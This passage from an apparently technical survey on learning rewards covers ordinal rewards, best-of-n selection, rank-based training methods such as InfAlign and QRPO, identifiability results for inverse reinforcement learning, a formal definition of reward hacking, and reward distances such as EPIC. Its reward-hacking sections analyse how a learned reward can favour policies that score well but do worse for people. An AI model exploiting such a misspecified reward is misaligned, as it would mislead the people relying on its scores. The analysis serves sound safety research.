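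The comparison does require that people have judged shutdown as one of the outcomes. A reward model trained only on pairs of chatbot responses has no data on shutdown, so a score above zero isn't evidence that acting is better than being off. Adding one judgement about shutdown may not be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task, which would give a single reference point for all tasks. That assumption is plausible for a chatbot, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves the patient much worse off than one that stops before the first cut.

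## Rewards that carry only an order

Most people could say which of the surgical robot's two stops is worse, but few could say by how much. Rescaling or shifting a set of values keeps the gaps between them in proportion. If people can supply only the order, any increasing transformation is admissible, including one that stretches some gaps and shrinks others. How much a developer can do with such a reward depends on whether people ranked single steps, complete courses of behaviour, or lotteries over those courses.

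Suppose a step can earn a low, middle or high reward, which a developer writes as 0, 1 and 3. Changing these numbers to 0, 2 and 3 keeps their order but reverses two comparisons between total rewards when there is no discounting.

| Comparison | With 0, 1, 3 | With 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle twice, or low then high | 2 < 3 | 4 > 3 |
| Middle for certain, or an even gamble on low and high | 1 < 1.5 | 2 > 1.5 |

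The top row involves no chance, so an order of steps can't decide even between two fixed courses of behaviour. If people rank complete courses, their ranking settles the top row directly, but not the bottom row, because the gamble there could lead to either of two courses. To settle the bottom row, people would have to rank lotteries. A consistent ranking of lotteries determines the returns up to a choice of unit and zero point, so the reward would no longer be merely ordinal.

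Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, shows that two sets of rewards with the same order can favor different policies. The example is a task that never ends, with a discount of 0.5. At each step the agent can take a small reward and stay where it is, or take a big one with a 50% chance of earning nothing on the next step. If nothing, the small reward and the big reward are set to 0, 1 and 2, always taking the big reward is worth 3.2 and always taking the small one is worth 2. If they are set to 0, 9 and 10, the big reward is worth 16 and the small one 18.

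If the only possible rewards are zero and a single positive value, the size of that value doesn't affect the ranking of policies, since changing it only rescales the reward. So if a checker gives 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, the choice of 1 needs no further justification for ranking policies. With a third level, such as partial credit, the choice of values can change the ranking.

### What error-free comparisons reveal

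Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues is about how much people reveal about a reward when they compare fragments of behaviour without mistakes. The theorem uses *zero-preserving monotonic transformations*, which keep the rewards of all steps in the same order and keep zero at zero. Zero matters because comparing a step with the empty fragment shows whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero.

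The theorem gives two limits that hold in every environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive number, or changing the reward of an impossible step, never alters the comparisons. Apart from changes to impossible steps, any transformation that isn't zero-preserving and monotonic does alter them. The environment determines which transformations between those limits preserve the comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues give a tiny example at each extreme.

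In one example, the agent earns a positive reward for its only move and then zero forever. Every fragment that includes the move has the same positive return, so the comparisons show only that the reward is positive. In the other, the agent stays in one state and repeatedly chooses between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. With γ = 0.9, taking the weaker action twice returns 1.9, the same as taking the stronger one once. People would judge these fragments equal, and that tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Because fragments can join several steps, an order of fragments can sometimes yield a ratio scale.

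Comparisons of complete courses give less information. For the delivery robot, an error-free judge ranks a successful climb (a return of 10) above the ramp (9), and the ramp above a fall (−5). Returns of 10, 6 and −5 would also fit those judgements. But the stairs return 7 on average, so they are worse than a ramp worth 9 and better than a ramp worth 6. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough to find a best policy in environments where outcomes depend on chance. In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, the top-ranked course gives a best policy. Even then, the order of courses doesn't rank all policies, because a policy can choose between courses at random.

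Comparing fragments would be enough to determine the robot's choice in the original building. People would judge the final step to the door equally good by either route, and a fall worse than nothing. If reaching the door has reward d, the ramp is worth 0.9d and the stairs less than 0.8d, however bad a fall is. Now suppose the robot succeeds on the stairs 95% of the time and d is 10, so the ramp is worth 9. If a fall has reward −5, the stairs are worth 9.25 and are the better choice. If a fall has reward −20, they are worth 8.5 and the ramp is better. Comparing fragments can't distinguish −5 from −20, because a fall ends the episode and ranks last either way.

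### Why best-of-n needs only ranks

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the responses, so ranks are enough to predict how often it returns each one. Suppose a language model gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from the lowest reward to the highest. With n = 2, the user sees the lowest response only if both samples are that response, which has a probability of 0.5² = 0.25. The user sees one of the lower two with probability 0.8² = 0.64, which leaves 0.39 for the middle response and 0.36 for the highest. In general, if Fᵢ is the probability that a single sample ranks no higher than response i,

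P(best-of-n returns i) = Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for any language model whose responses never tie. The formula uses only the order of the rewards, so three responses have the same best-of-n probabilities whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and a million. For the same three responses, doubling the rewards changed the optimum of KL-regularised training. Best-of-n also gives the same result if each prompt's rewards go through a different increasing transformation.

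The size of the improvement depends on the numbers. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-2 raises the average reward from 0.7 to 1.11, and with 0, 1 and 100, from 20.3 to 36.39. The claim that the average rises is meaningful even when rewards carry only an order, because best-of-n stochastically dominates a single sample, with at least as much probability above every cut-off. This holds only for rewards from the model that did the choosing, which may disagree with the people it stands in for.

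### Turning ranks into a reward for training

Several methods train on ranks to avoid sampling n responses for every answer. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the *calibrated reward* of a response as the probability that it beats a random response from the starting policy to the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win. For the three responses above, this gives 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90. Any increasing transformation of the original rewards leaves these numbers unchanged. If every individual response is improbable, as is typical for long texts, the calibrated rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt.

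Calibrated rewards also connect best-of-n to KL-regularised training. Multiplying each response's starting probability by twice its calibrated reward gives the best-of-2 distribution of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. For larger n and rare responses, best-of-n multiplies the starting probability by nCⁿ⁻¹, where C is the calibrated reward. KL-regularised training would reach the same policy with log C as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1).

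Amini and colleagues train a model to match the best-of-n distribution directly, so that only one sample is needed instead of n. They tested this on a small model that writes film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Their method produced half of the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and closeness to the starting policy among the training methods they compared, but best-of-n sampling itself still did better.

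Balashankar and colleagues adjust the calibrated reward, C, to suit how people will use the model. If users will see the best of four responses, an occasional excellent response matters more than steady good ones, so they train on e^(10C). Moving a response from the 90th percentile to the top then raises the reward about 55 times as much as moving it from the 50th to the 60th. If attackers will keep trying until the model produces something harmful, the worst response matters most, so the training reward becomes −e^(−10C). Compared with the best alternative, these rewards raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and 8% on summarisation, and the worst-of-four win rate by up to 5% on a harmlessness task. The judge was a larger model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. They estimated each calibrated reward from 100 sampled responses, and by their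 error bound the estimate is within about 0.14 of the true value for 95% of prompts.

Ranks also solve a technical problem. The constant Z in the KL-regularised optimum is a sum over every possible response, and DPO trains on pairs of responses because Z cancels in the difference between them. Estimating Z from samples is hard because rare, very high rewards dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. They replace each reward with its quantile t, the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. Quantiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so

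Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1),

which is about 2,200 when β is 0.1. Each response then has its own target and needs no partner. Training should multiply its probability by e^(t/β)/Z, which makes a top response ten times as likely and a median one about a fifteenth as likely.

The QRPO method raised the average share of tests passed on programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. In chat, it had the highest length-adjusted win rates on both datasets when training started from a Llama model. When training started from a Mistral model, it was ahead by only 0.4 points on one dataset and tied on the other.

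QRPO uses rewards only to find ranks, although Matrenok and colleagues describe it as learning from absolute rewards. For one of the chat datasets, they estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so the transformed reward was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. REBEL, a rival method that fits the sizes of reward differences, reached only 26.1% on the programming problems. QRPO's gains are therefore not evidence that the sizes of the original rewards carried useful information.

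Quantiles and calibrated rewards depend on the starting policy, so they are not an absolute scale. If its probabilities for the three responses were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the calibrated rewards would be 0.10, 0.35 and 0.75. The middle response was closer to the highest before and is now closer to the lowest, even though the responses are the same. The gap between two calibrated rewards measures how many of the starting policy's responses fall between them. A dangerous response and a merely clumsy one can therefore get nearly the same score if the starting policy rarely produces anything as bad as either.

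### Judging best-of-n by win rate

Researchers disagree about how good best-of-n is, partly because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues judged it by expected true reward and found that more complicated methods could do better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, later judged it by win rate, the probability that its response beats one from the starting policy, and found that more complicated methods could not do better.

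Their analysis measures a reward model's error ε by how often it disagrees with the true reward about two random responses from the starting policy. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's win rate falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most

nε log(1/ε) + E.

The term nε log(1/ε) grows with n because drawing more samples produces more responses that the reward model overrates. E falls as n grows, but is large if the comparison policy often produces responses that the starting policy rarely does. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method that only samples from the starting policy and scores the samples can guarantee a much better result, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

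Best-of-n can fail when n is too large. Suppose one response in 1,000 is terrible, and the reward model ranks it first but orders all the others correctly. The model then misorders only about 0.2% of pairs. Best-of-100 returns the terrible response 9.5% of the time and wins about 90% of comparisons, but best-of-10,000 returns it almost every time and nearly always loses. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from a fixed top share of the samples. Picking from the top tenth returns the terrible response about 1% of the time, however many samples the developer draws, and wins about 94% of comparisons.

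That 94% doesn't depend on how terrible the response is. Suppose its true reward is −1,000 and every other response earns between 0 and 1. Picking from the top tenth then has an expected reward below −9, while the starting policy's is between −1 and 0. The method wins nearly every comparison but lowers the expected reward. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected reward. They reply that if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond its order. This reply is strong if the comparisons are error-free. Noisy comparisons do carry information about the gaps between rewards, but using it requires assuming a formula for the noise. A developer who already knows that some responses are catastrophic has a reason to distrust the win rate even without such a formula.

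### Rules for acting on ordinal rewards

In tasks with many steps, a developer who has only ordered rewards must add a rule for combining them. Weng starts by counting how often a course of behaviour earns each level of reward, with later steps counting for less. A policy is at least as good as another if its rewards stochastically dominate the other's, but in many pairs neither policy dominates, so this test leaves them unranked.

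Weng ranks the rest using axioms from measurement theory. Any two sets of counts must be comparable, adding the same rewards to both must not change which is better, and any advantage must outweigh any disadvantage if it recurs often enough. Weng proves that these axioms hold exactly when each level can be given a number so that the better set of counts always has the higher total. Accepting the axioms therefore means accepting numerical rewards, and the only remaining question is where the numbers come from.

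In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng proposes taking the number for each reward level from a *reference point*, such as the rewards that some familiar policy earns. The number is the share of the reference's rewards at or below that level, which is the same quantile that QRPO used years later. If the reference earns nothing, the small reward and the big reward equally often, the numbers are evenly spaced, and the agent in the earlier example should take the big reward. If the reference earns the small reward 90% of the time and the big one 10%, the numbers are 0, 0.9 and 1, and the agent should take the small reward. Weng acknowledges that this replaces the problem of choosing numbers with that of choosing a reference.

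An agent can compare its available actions with each other instead of with an outside reference. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) scores an action by its probability of earning a better reward than a random alternative. The agent's choice can then depend on options it doesn't take. For example, with reward levels numbered from 1 to 5, action A always earns 3, and B earns 5 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise. A beats B 60% of the time, so the agent chooses A. Adding C, which earns 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, changes the scores to 0.50 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.48 for C. The agent then switches from A to B, even though it doesn't choose C.

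Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, built this rule into Q-learning and a neural-network version of it. They compared ordinal and ordinary learners on two standard control tasks, then repeated the tests after subtracting the lowest reward from all rewards and dividing by 100. On one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, the ordinary network's success rate was only about 60% with the altered rewards, while the ordinal network's was close to 100%. With the original rewards, the two networks ended up about equally good. Altering the rewards this way cannot affect the ordinal learner, because it receives only their order, which stays the same.

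Zap and colleagues avoid numerical rewards partly because such rewards let enough cured patients make up for one death, which Weng's last axiom requires. But their own rule can accept a greater risk of death. Suppose one treatment cures 99% of patients and kills 1%, while another always brings an improvement short of a cure. The rule picks the first treatment because it gives the better result 99% of the time. Since outcomes have no numerical rewards, a developer can't prevent this by lowering the reward for death. Zap and colleagues suggest that a policy could avoid certain levels completely, but a ban on any chance of death would rule out most surgery.

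Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, let the developer choose how much risk to accept by setting a level τ. Given an order of final outcomes, their agent seeks the policy with the best τ-quantile, which is the median outcome when τ = 0.5. The delivery robot falls on 20% of climbs, and its order ranks a successful climb above the ramp and the ramp above a fall. The τ-quantile for the stairs is a fall if τ is 0.2 or less, so the robot takes the ramp; for any higher τ it is a successful climb, and the robot takes the stairs. The choice of τ replaces the missing information about how bad a fall is.

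An agent that maximises a quantile can also change its plan without learning anything unexpected. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of breaking down on the way to the building, which is as bad as a fall, and a 15% chance of falling if it then takes the stairs. Let τ be 0.3. Before the robot sets out, it calculates that taking the stairs has a 32% chance of ending badly and taking the ramp has a 20% chance, so it plans to take the ramp. Once it has arrived safely, the stairs carry only a 15% risk, so it prefers them. Gilbert and Weng deal with this by having the agent fix its policy at the start and keep to it. An agent that maximises expected return has no such conflict, because its best plan from the start is also best from every state it might reach.

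## Same best policy and same ranking of policies

An agent that maximises expected return needs more than an order of outcomes, but many reward functions give it the same best policy. A smaller group of these also rank all the other policies in the same way. The data therefore have to determine more about the reward if a developer needs the full ranking than if they need only the best policy.

### Dividing rewards into classes

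Skalse and colleagues sort rewards into classes to decide whether data are sufficient for a use. For anything that depends on the reward, such as people's comparisons or the best policy, two rewards are in the same class if they give the same output. Even with unlimited data, a developer can learn only which of the data's classes contains the true reward. The data are sufficient for a use if all the rewards within each of those classes also give the same output for that use.

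Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same error-free comparisons as rewards of 30, 2 and 1, so the two sets are in the same class for that data source. They are also in the same class for best-of-n, which depends only on order. But they are in different classes for ranking policies. Under the first set, a policy that always gives the middle response has the same expected reward as one that chooses between the other two with equal probability, while under the second set its expected reward is lower.

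If data don't determine some feature of the reward, nothing computed from those data alone can determine it. For example, comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine a constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt, so no policy or score derived from those comparisons alone can recover it.

This way of sorting rewards fits Definition 33, Suppes and Zinnes's test for meaningful statements. A statement about a reward is meaningful for a data source if, within each of the source's classes, it is either true for every reward or false for every reward.

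The link is an interpretation. Skalse and colleagues describe their work as a study of partial identifiability, or how far data can determine an unknown quantity, and they assume that a true reward exists. Their framework therefore covers Suppes and Zinnes's uniqueness problem but not the representation problem. It has no class for circular preferences, because no reward can represent them.

### Moving reward between chance outcomes

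Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin. One reward function gives 1 however the coin lands, and another gives 10 for heads and −8 for tails. Both average 1, so every policy has the same expected return under either. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S'-redistribution*, after the symbol for a random next state. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

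E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')],

where the average is over the next states that the action can lead to. The rewards of impossible steps can change freely, because those steps have probability zero. Replacing the delivery robot's stairs reward with a flat 7 was an S'-redistribution.

As in the robot's handrail example, the two rewards can stop being equivalent when the transition probabilities change. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the second reward averages 2.8, while the first still averages 1. This problem doesn't arise in papers that let the reward depend only on the state and action, because the reward is then the same for heads and tails.

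A policy's Q-values determine the reward up to S'-redistribution and nothing else. By definition,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S')] + γE[V(S')],

and V is the average of the Q-values over the policy's actions. Anyone who knows the policy, its Q-values and the environment can therefore calculate V and subtract it, which leaves the average reward of each action. The calculation doesn't show how that average splits between heads and tails. Nor does watching an agent that picks its actions by comparing Q-values.

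### What an expert's behaviour reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning requires an assumption about how experts choose actions. A common one is that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they take each action with probability proportional to exp(A(s, a)/τ). A is the action's advantage under the best policy, and τ is a temperature that sets how often they err.

In the two-route example, route one returned 0.9 and route two 0.5, so their advantages are 0 and −0.4. With τ = 0.2, the expert takes route one 88% of the time. An observer who knows τ can work backwards from the odds:

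0.2 × log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 0.4.

The observer learns the gap between the returns but not the value of the starting state. Returns of −1.1 and −1.5, which came from shaping the same reward, would produce the same behaviour. The behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined, and these numbers form a potential. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The observer could detect a doubling of the reward, because the expert would then take route one 98% of the time. The theorem also covers experts who maximise their return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

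An expert who never errs reveals less, because the behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Theorem 3.2 describes all the rewards that fit, which differ by what Skalse and colleagues call *optimality-preserving transformations*. To construct one of these rewards, choose any value Ψ(s) for each state, with zero for terminal states. Then choose a penalty for each action, which must be zero for the best actions and positive for all others. Finally, set the average reward of each action to

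E[R₂(s, a, S')] = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − penalty(s, a).

Ψ(s) is then the value of s under the best policy. If the penalties kept their original sizes, the transformation would only be shaping and S'-redistribution. But the penalties can change size, so the penalty for route two, originally 0.4, could be 0.001 or four million.

Theorem 3.2 assumes that the expert sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. Under this assumption, an expert who always takes the ramp can't have a reward of zero everywhere, because the ramp and the stairs would then be tied and the expert would sometimes take the stairs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if experts break ties in any other way, their behaviour isn't enough in general to identify even the set of best policies.

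The table combines these results with those for comparisons and lotteries. It applies to a single environment where the agent can reach every state, and to unlimited data.

| What depends on the reward | Changes to the reward that don't affect it | Determines the policy ranking? | Determines the best policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, with known noise | Impossible steps only | Yes | Yes |
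| Boltzmann-rational behaviour, with known τ | Shaping, S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over complete courses | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, positive scaling, impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| The ranking of all policies | Shaping, S'-redistribution, positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| The set of best policies | Optimality-preserving transformations | Rarely | Yes |
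| Error-free comparisons of complete courses | At least those for lotteries | Not in general | Not in general |

Two data sources can each reveal something about the reward that the other doesn't. For example, Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals the unit of reward, while choices between lotteries reveal how a bet's reward splits between heads and tails. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always determines more about the reward than either does alone.

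### Why the same best policy is a weak standard

Suppose an agent takes one of three actions, A, B or C, and the episode then ends. The learned reward is 10, 9 and 0 for the three actions, and the true reward is 10, 0 and 9. A is best under both, so an agent that perfectly optimises the learned reward also gets the highest true reward. But if training settles on B, the agent gets 1 less than the maximum learned reward and 10 less than the maximum true reward. If the agent had been trained on the true reward and fallen short by 1, it would have chosen C.

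The penalty in KL-regularised training keeps the policy from fully maximising the learned reward. With β = 5 and a starting policy that picks each of the three actions equally often, the optimal policy under this penalty picks them with probabilities 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. Training therefore lowers the expected true reward from 6.3 to 5.7, even though the learned reward gives the correct best action. With β = 1, the policy picks A more often, and the expected true reward rises to 7.3.

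Skalse and Abate show that every environment, except those with only one state and two actions, allows two rewards with the same best policies but different rankings. With one state and two actions, the ranking depends only on which action is better, so the best policy determines it. The best policies can also determine the ranking in a few larger cases. For example, if A and B are tied for best and C is the only other action, a policy is worse the more often it picks C, whatever the exact reward values are.

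The weak standard, which requires only the same best policies, tolerates more error about how the expert behaves. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour still finds the best policies if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To find the right ranking, the learner can be wrong only about the temperature. Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and the expert picks A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The learner correctly puts A first but concludes that B and C are equally good.

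### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Skalse and colleagues left open which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

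All three changes clearly preserve the ranking. The harder part is to show that nothing else does.

The proof describes each policy by its *visit counts*, the discounted number of times it is expected to take each possible step. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, these are:

| Policy | Stairs to door | Stairs to fall | Ramp to landing | Landing to door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the stairs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
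| Toss a fair coin | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Always the ramp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The expected return is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that step, so it is a linear function of the visit counts. For the coin toss, it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 = 8.

Now suppose two rewards rank all policies alike. They must also tie the same policies, and these ties carry a lot of information. In the one-step example with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, always choosing B ties with choosing A 90% of the time and C 10%. Any reward with the same ranking must preserve that tie, so B must stay nine tenths of the way from C to A. Rewards of 10, 8 and 0 keep the three actions in order but break the tie. The same reasoning in larger environments shows that the two expected returns must satisfy

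J₁(π) = aJ₂(π) + b, with a > 0.

Although a ranking of all policies gives only their order, it determines their expected returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, because stochastic policies play the same role as lotteries in expected utility theory. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way therefore give each policy the same regret, up to a positive scale factor.

Positive scaling accounts for a, and giving every starting state the potential −b accounts for b. The remaining changes leave every policy's expected return the same, and Skalse and Abate find them by counting dimensions. An environment with two states and two actions has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible steps, so a reward consists of eight numbers. The visit counts of all policies span three dimensions, which leaves five dimensions in which the reward can change without affecting any policy's expected return. S'-redistribution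 supplies four of them, and shaping whose potential averages zero over the starting states supplies the fifth. The totals also match for any other number of states and actions, so no other kind of change preserves every expected return.

For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the condition is simpler. Nothing random follows the response, so there is no reward to redistribute, and two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when

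R'(x, y) = aR(x, y) + c(x).

The transformation can add a different constant for each prompt, but it must multiply all rewards by the same positive factor a. Suppose cooking and coding prompts are equally common, and one chatbot beats another by 1 point on cooking but loses by 0.5 on coding. The first chatbot is better on average. Tripling the rewards for coding increases its loss there to 1.5, which makes the second chatbot better on average. Best-of-n would still pick the same responses. Data that leave each prompt's factor undetermined, as comparisons do when the noise in each response is unknown, are therefore enough for best-of-n but not for ranking chatbots.

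### Rewards that never reverse a comparison

Instead of requiring identical rankings, a developer might accept a learned reward that misses some distinctions between policies, as long as it never puts a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a reward exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the rewards rank some pair of those policies in strictly opposite orders.

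Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the learned reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two, although the owner prefers the second. If the learned reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no such reversal occurs. When the robot cleans one more of the two rewarded rooms, the most it can give up is the kitchen, which leaves the owner's total unchanged.

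That holds only if the robot's choice of rooms involves no randomness. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and no other room, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Their values are 0.6 and 0.5 under the learned reward but 0.6 and 1.5 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove in the reward-hacking paper that, over the set of all policies, two rewards that never reverse a strict comparison either rank all policies identically or include a *trivial* reward, which gives every policy the same expected return. Expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, so each non-trivial reward has a direction of change in those counts that raises its return fastest. If the two rewards' directions differ, then starting from any policy that takes every action sometimes, some small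 change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If the directions are the same, the returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so the rankings are identical.

The result also applies to pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose the true values of three responses are 10, 9 and 0, and a checker passes the first two. The checker never reverses a comparison between two individual responses, but it can reverse a comparison between two models. A model that always gives the second response has a pass rate of 100% and an average true value of 9. A model that gives the first response 95% of the time and the third 5% of the time has a lower pass rate, 95%, but a higher average true value, 9.5. Comparisons between models like these are the relevant ones because language models usually sample their responses.

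### Policies that training can reach

One objection is that training never visits most policies. A competent algorithm won't produce a terrible policy, so reversals among terrible policies may not matter. The reward-hacking paper partly answers this by showing that the theorem still holds when the set includes only policies whose expected return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem requires only that the set contain a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it.

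Such restrictions can still limit the damage. In the earlier example, options A, B and C have learned rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and true rewards of 10, 0 and 9. If we allow only policies whose expected learned reward is within 0.1 of the best, the two rewards still rank some of these policies in opposite orders. But none of them chooses B more than 10% of the time, so each gets an expected true reward within 1 of the best, whereas always choosing B would fall 10 short.

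For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has a partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and never reverses a strict comparison. To construct this partner, they gradually change the original reward towards one that reverses some comparison, and stop when the first pair of policies becomes tied. In one environment with two states and two actions, they found that rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 conceivable orders of the four deterministic policies, and a partner lies at the boundary between one order and the next.

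*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. The delivery robot's three policies are such a case, because the coin toss lies halfway between the other two. Every reward ranks the ramp first and the stairs last, or the reverse, or ties all three. So if two rewards rank the policies differently, either they reverse a comparison or one of them is trivial. The correction matters little in practice, since most sets of policies don't lie on a line. The paper also gives a new proof of the theorem for sets with volume, and this proof extends to errors in a model of the environment.

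The guarantee for finite sets offers limited reassurance. Computers store a network's weights with limited precision, so any training run technically chooses from a finite set of policies. But that set is extremely dense, so the reward may be able to change only slightly before two policies tie. The theorem also shows only that a safe partner exists, not that a reward learned from data will be one.

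If the set of available policies is infinite but has no volume, the learned reward may or may not reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 10, 5 and 0, and learned returns of 10, 0 and 0. If the agent can choose A or any mixture of B and C, no comparison reverses. If it can choose B or any mixture of A and C, one does, because a mixture of 30% A and 70% C has a lower true return than B (3 against 5) but a higher learned return (3 against 0).

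Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable is well supported, because a learned reward would have to match the true ranking exactly to be unhackable. But it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimized. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 are hackable with respect to rewards of 10, 8.99 and 0, but choosing between policies by the wrong one can never lose more than 0.01 in reward. The definition of hackability also treats undervaluing a policy the same as overvaluing one. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's reward may give a low score to a policy that solves climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

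## Distances between reward functions

An exact test of equivalence returns only yes or no, so it treats the difference between rewards of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 8.99, 0) the same as the difference between a reward and its opposite. We need a distance to tell small errors from large ones.

The Euclidean distance between two reward functions can be large when they rank every policy the same and small when they rank every policy in reverse. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rewards at every step. For example, if three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, multiplying the rewards by 100 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but gives a reward function about 221 away. If the rewards are instead 0, 0.001 and 0.002, negating them reverses the ranking but gives a reward function only about 0.004 away.

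### Three steps to a distance

A better distance ignores differences that don't matter, so it can be zero between two different reward functions. Such a distance is called a *pseudometric*. Like an ordinary distance, it is zero from any reward function to itself, it is the same in both directions, and going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y.

Most pseudometrics for rewards are computed in the same three steps. First, we replace each reward with a *canonical form*, a single representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping. We then divide each canonical form by its size to remove differences in scale, and measure the distance between the two normalized forms.

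For three responses to one prompt, the canonical form is each reward minus the average of the three. The *Pearson distance* covers the other two steps. If ρ is the correlation between two rewards,

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The table compares a true reward of 0, 1 and 2 with four learned ones. The last column is the most that a developer can lose by trusting the learned reward's comparison of two policies, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

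| Learned reward | Pearson distance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a policy that always gives the middle response has the same expected learned reward as one that gives the top response 10% of the time and the bottom response otherwise. Their true values are 1 and 0.2, so choosing the second policy loses 0.8 out of a possible 2.

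That row also shows that the distance suits some uses better than others. Both rewards rank the three responses in the same order, so they are interchangeable for best-of-n, but their distance is 0.21. The rewards (0, 0.1, 2) and (0.1, 0, 2) are only 0.04 apart, although they rank the bottom two responses in opposite orders. The distance concerns policies that mix responses, and the swap matters little for those policies.

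### EPIC

In environments with many steps, finding a canonical form takes more work, because shaping can change every state by a different amount. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solved this with a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

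where S, A and S' are states and an action drawn at random, independently of one another. To see why this removes shaping, let m be the average potential of a random state and add up what the potential contributes to each term.

| Term | Contribution of the potential |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S') | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S') | γm − γ²m |

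The potential terms all cancel in the canonical form. A numerical check uses two states, X and Y, with γ = 0.9 and both states equally likely in the averages. The original reward is 1 for moving from X to Y and 0 otherwise. Shaping it with potentials of 0 at X and 10 at Y changes the reward a lot but leaves the canonical form the same.

| Step | Original | Shaped | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
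| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.275 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
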